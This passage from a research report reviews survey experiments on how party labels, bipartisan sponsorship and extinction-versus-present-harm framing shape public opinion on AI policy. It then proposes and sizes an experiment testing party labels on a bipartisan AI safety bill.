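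Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning who sees the party label. Researchers have run such experiments on other issues for years, but on AI they have mostly tested messages without party labels.

### Endorsements from one party or both

In Geoffrey Cohen's welfare experiment, every report set one party against the other. In *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion* (2014), Toby Bolsen, James Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook also tested the effect of support from both parties. They asked people about an energy law and varied what each group was told about which politicians backed it.

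Party loyalty influenced opinions less when people learned that support for the law crossed party lines, but learning that the two parties had reached a consensus did not have the same effect. A likely reason is that loyal supporters can still follow their party when both parties agree, but have no clear position to follow when their party's members disagree. Asking people to form an accurate opinion also reduced the influence of party loyalty.

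The wording of a bipartisan message may therefore matter. The FRONTIER Act had three sponsors from each party, which shows voters only that some politicians on each side support it. Voters might respond differently to an endorsement by both parties' leaders.

Bipartisan framing might also help by removing the impression of partisan conflict. In a 2014 survey experiment, Curry (2015) told some people that a new law had passed amid partisan conflict or through convoluted procedures. Those people were less likely to approve of the law, which fits Atkinson's finding that heated debate lowers support for a bill.

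### Whether voters reward cooperation

Americans often tell pollsters that they want the parties to work together. In *Electoral Incentives and Partisan Conflict in Congress*, Harbridge and Malhotra (2011) tested the extent of this preference in two experiments with about 1,000 people in October 2008.

In one experiment, half the respondents read that about 30 percent of the bills introduced in a recent House session had significant support from both parties, while the other half read that about 80 percent of the bills that became law had such support. Both figures were accurate. Among people who saw the lower figure, 55 percent had little or no confidence in Congress, compared with 46 percent of those who saw the higher one. The effect was about the same for strong partisans, weak partisans and independents.

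The two groups also read different figures, one about proposals and the other about finished laws, so some of the extra confidence may have come from reading that Congress had passed something. Harbridge and Malhotra thought this unlikely because nobody saw both figures.

In the other experiment, Democrats judged Bud Cramer, an Alabama Democrat, Republicans judged Steve LaTourette, an Ohio Republican, and independents judged one of the two, chosen at random. Both men's voting records had changed sharply between 2006 and 2007. Half the respondents read about 2007, when the congressman almost always sided with his party on key issues, and half read about 2006, when he sided with each party about half the time.

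| Respondents | Effect of the bipartisan record on approval (scale of 0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Independents | +11 points |
| Weak partisans | +12 points |
| Strong partisans | −7.5 points |

These effects roughly canceled out, so the bipartisan record made no significant difference overall. Strong partisans liked a cooperative Congress but gave lower ratings to a member of their own party who cooperated. Strong partisans are also more likely to vote, especially in primaries, so a politician in a safe seat has reason to avoid looking bipartisan.

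Sponsoring an AI safety bill with the other party may carry less of this risk. The member in the experiment had sided with the other party on half of the key votes, while a Republican who sponsors one such bill with a Democrat can still vote with Republicans on everything else. The risk would grow if Republican leaders took a firm position against such bills.

Members of Congress seem to respond to these incentives. Harbridge and Malhotra measured the share of each House member's cosponsored bills that had support from both parties. In the 2005–2006 Congress, the share was 59 percent for Jim Costa, a Democrat from an evenly divided California district, and 24 percent for Barbara Lee, whose California district voted 87 percent Democratic. Advocates looking for a sponsor in each party may have the most success with members from competitive districts, but those members are also the most likely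 to lose their seats.

In 2014 Harbridge, Malhotra and Brian Harrison published two further experiments, this time on laws with broadly popular goals. Respondents could recognize a bipartisan process, but their preference for one did not outweigh what they wanted for their own party. The three wrote for the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2014) that this was a bad sign for more divisive issues. Harbridge (by then Harbridge-Yong) later found with D.J. Flynn that Americans generally prefer compromise to gridlock. But people also approved of Congress's handling of policy when a partisan fight ended in a win for their own side, according to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research.

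### Hearing an opponent agree

Democrats may listen to a Republican who warns about AI because they did not expect the warning. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such surprises on 1,983 Republican and Democratic adults in the United States in September 2025.

Each participant chose a political issue from a list and wrote down their position on it. They then exchanged up to four rounds of messages with an AI chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of one of the parties. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's party and whether it agreed with the participant. They compared each combination with the most familiar kind of political conversation, in which someone from your own party agrees with you.

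Before the conversations, participants rated their own party 47.5 points warmer than the other on a scale from 0 to 100. Talking with someone from the other party who agreed with them narrowed that difference by 5.3 points, mainly because participants felt warmer toward the other party. Talking with someone from their own party who disagreed narrowed it by 3.1 points, mainly because participants felt colder toward their own party. Conversations with an opponent who agreed also reduced the gap participants perceived between the parties on the issue by 9.6 points out of 100.

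An opponent who disagreed, as people would expect, also narrowed the difference in warmth by 3.0 points, so surprise does not explain all of the narrowing. Kim and colleagues suspect that this was partly because they had told the chatbot to stay civil. The 3.0-point effect disappeared when they counted only participants who had correctly understood the chatbot's position.

None of the conversations measurably changed people's own positions. When 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey at least a month later, nearly all the other effects had disappeared. People also enjoyed the surprising conversations less. After talking with an opponent who agreed with them, they were 0.6 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to have such discussions again.

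If AI risk works the same way, a Democrat who hears a Republican warn about it may think better of Republicans without becoming more worried about AI. But these participants had chosen issues they already cared about. Most voters have thought little about AI policy, so their opinions might be easier to change.

### Whether extinction headlines distract from present harms

Most experiments on AI messages have varied the warning without mentioning political parties. They can address a long-running argument over whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. If it does, advocates who warn of catastrophe could be hurting their allies in child-safety and consumer groups.

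*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about extinction, others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and others read about AI's benefits. A comparison group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

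Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter. Extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February experiment and by 0.25 in June. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, whatever they had read.

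The best evidence that extinction headlines distract from present harms came in May, when they lowered the rated impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In the larger June experiment, the estimate was a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In February, extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause present harms.

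A warning about extinction therefore probably does not make an audience less worried about deepfakes or lost jobs. That is reassuring for campaigns that want to discuss both, as Engagious's most successful script did. But critics who call extinction warnings a distraction often mean that they take up limited space in newspapers and time in Congress. Editors can stop covering biased hiring software even while readers stay worried about it, and an experiment in which researchers choose the headlines cannot detect that.

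Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about signing a petition for responsible AI development, but they analyze only the ratings in their article. They did not link any of the warnings to a political party.

### A politician's statement about jobs

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) points out, in a review of earlier research, that attitudes and behavior do not always change together. Its experiments therefore measured whether conversations with AI led people to sign petitions and donate money, as well as their attitudes. They tested AI's ability to persuade, not messages about the danger of AI.

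An experiment on AI and jobs shows that opinion and action can diverge. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy just before the 2024 American presidential election. Some read nothing about AI policy, while others read one of three versions of a statement by a fictitious politician with no party label. The optimistic version promised new jobs and support for AI, the pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, and the balanced version combined the two.

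Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign any of three petitions on Change.org. Among those who read no statement, 64 percent wanted intervention and 45 percent were willing to sign. The table shows how each statement changed those shares.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
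| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

The balanced statement made people more likely to want politicians to act but less likely to act themselves, so a campaign that measured only opinion would have counted it as a success.

Battiston and colleagues conclude that "politicizing" AI reduces people's willingness to mobilize, which may explain why politicians avoid the subject. This conclusion goes beyond their evidence. The pessimistic statement, the closest of the three to what advocates of stricter rules say, did not significantly reduce willingness to sign. In addition, no participants read the same statements attributed to a scientist or a journalist, so the experiment cannot show whether the politician or the content made people less willing to sign.

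About 43 percent of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent did so on the website. The researchers could not tell which statement the signers had read, so the table shows effects on stated intentions.

The statements had similar effects on people with different political ideologies. About two months later, the researchers interviewed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining effects on the policies they favored. Around 40 percent had read at least one article about AI or automation, and 25 percent had looked up a political leader's position. The researchers reported these measures of attention only for the sample as a whole, not for each statement.

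### AI policies without party labels

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked what kinds of AI rules people prefer. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. Respondents saw pairs of invented proposals and chose one from each. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, put government or companies in charge, and set national or international rules.

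People chose a proposal that put safety first about 56 percent of the time and one that put innovation first about 44 percent of the time. The other two features made about a quarter as much difference. Americans strongly preferred safety but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

People on the left and the right had similar preferences. But this result combines seven countries and compares people by ideology rather than party. More importantly, none of the proposals had a party label, so the agreement may not last if people start following their party instead of judging the proposals for themselves.

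Pollsters have sometimes attached a politician's name to AI policy without testing its effect. In December 2025, Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, polled voters on the proposed ban on state AI laws. In one question, it told Democrats that Donald Trump and some Republicans were the main people proposing the ban, then asked whether Democratic leaders should support or oppose it. No comparison group answered the same question without Trump's name, so it is unclear how much his name affected the answers.

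### What the experiments leave out

No published experiment appears to have measured whether bipartisan framing makes people pay more attention to AI risk, or to have randomly attached one or both parties' names to a warning about it. The table shows how close the main experiments come to doing either.

| Experiment | About AI | Varied party information | Attention | Opinion | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
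| Harbridge and Malhotra | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Kim and colleagues | No, participants chose the issue | Yes | Only to check that people were reading | Yes | No |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Yes | No | No | Yes | Asked about a petition, not analyzed in the article |
| Battiston and colleagues | Yes, mainly jobs | No | Two months later, not compared by statement | Yes | Intention to sign a petition |
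| Lundgren and Tallberg | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

Some of the experiments include party information and others are about AI, but none do both. Almost all the results are about opinion, and people can support a policy without paying attention to it. A bipartisan label could even raise support while reducing attention, if people trust the proposal more but find it less interesting.

Most of these experiments could not have detected a change in attention because the researchers paid people to take part. Battiston and colleagues also required participants to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing. This ensured that people had read the statement, so the experiment could not show who would otherwise have ignored it.

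A trial at Villanova University may fill part of the gap. Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, registered a plan to ask participants to think about their economic identity, their cultural identity or neither, then divide $100 among organizations that deal with different consequences of AI. This would show whether identity affects where people direct money, but the plan does not include party labels or measure reading time.

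### An experiment that could answer the question

A better test would use a real bill that has sponsors in both parties, such as the FRONTIER Act. Researchers could then change the label without inventing anything, as Harbridge and Malhotra did with true facts about Congress. Everyone would see the same short article about the bill's power to restrict an AI model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Only the description of its supporters would change:

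- "Members of Congress"
- "Democrats in Congress"
- "Republicans in Congress"
- "Democrats and Republicans in Congress"

Researchers would recruit supporters of both parties and, for the single-party labels, separately analyze people who saw their own party named and people who saw the other party named. Combining the two groups could hide a large effect. If support rose by five points in the first group and fell by five in the second, the average change would be zero.

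The experiment would begin with a page of six headlines on different subjects. One would be about the AI bill and carry the label. Participants could open whichever they liked, and the researchers would record how many opened the AI story. This would measure real attention better than reading time alone, because outside a survey most people never open the article.

Everyone would then see the AI article, whether or not they had chosen it, and the computer would time how long they spent on it before clicking a button to move on. If only the people who chose the article read it, the label might change who read it as well as what they thought, making the comparison unfair. Kim and colleagues timed participants in a similar way and found that they typically spent about 30 seconds reading each message.

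Researchers would then ask participants a question about the policy and offer to send a message to their representative. They would count the messages people actually sent, because the Change.org result shows that stated intentions can be misleading. A month later, they would ask the same people which issue mattered most to their vote, to see whether the label had a lasting effect on salience.

The researchers should announce in advance that their main comparison is between the two-party label and no label, because with several outcomes and four groups, some differences would otherwise look significant by chance. Comparing the two-party label with the label of the reader's own party would show whether adding the other party's name reduces support among strong partisans, as it did for Cramer and LaTourette.

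### How many people it would need

Suppose that 50 percent of people support the policy without a label, and that the two-party label raises this to 53 percent. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80 percent power, and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. The number of people needed in each group is then:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.53 × 0.47) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,350

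The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The middle term measures how much individual answers vary, and the last term is the square of the change the researchers want to detect. Because the change is squared, detecting a change half as large takes four times as many people.

Rounding up to 4,400 people per group leaves a small margin for unusable answers. Four groups would require 17,600 people, about 50 percent more than Battiston and colleagues surveyed. By the same calculation, Harbridge and Malhotra, with roughly 500 people per group, could reliably detect a change in a yes-or-no answer only if it was at least about nine percentage points. With her planned groups of 200 to 267, Wang could reliably detect only changes of at least 12 to 14 points. Bipartisan framing could easily have a smaller effect that studies of these sizes would miss.

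The table shows the effects that an experiment with 4,400 people per group could detect for each outcome. The starting levels are assumptions, except for the 3 percent for messages, which matches the share of people who signed a petition in Battiston and colleagues' experiment.

| Outcome | Without a label | Smallest increase detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the AI story | 20% | To about 22.4% |
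| Time spent reading | 60 seconds, with a standard deviation of 40 | About 2.4 seconds |
| Supported the policy | 50% | To about 53% |
| Sent a message to a representative | 3% | To about 4.1% |

In relative terms, the experiment would be least sensitive to effects on action. The share of people sending a message would have to rise by more than a third for the experiment to detect the change reliably, so a null result would not prove that the label had no effect on action.

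The experiment should ask about a policy that divides people. Support for safety testing is already above 80 percent in some polls, which leaves little room for a label to raise it. A pause in AI development would work better, since 48 percent favored one in *Politico*'s September poll. However, the researchers would then need a real bill proposing a pause, with sponsors from both parties.

Researchers would need a much larger study to learn whether a label changes the partisan gap. They would have to estimate the label's effect separately for Republicans and Democrats and compare the two estimates, each with its own sampling error. Detecting a three-point difference between those effects would require about 17,400 people per group, or nearly 70,000 across all four groups.

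An advocacy organization could run a cheaper experiment with its own mailing list by randomly varying the subject line of an email about the same bill and recording who opened the email, who followed the link and who contacted Congress. The results might not apply to other voters, since subscribers would already be unusually interested in AI, but subscribers are the people such organizations most often ask to call Congress.
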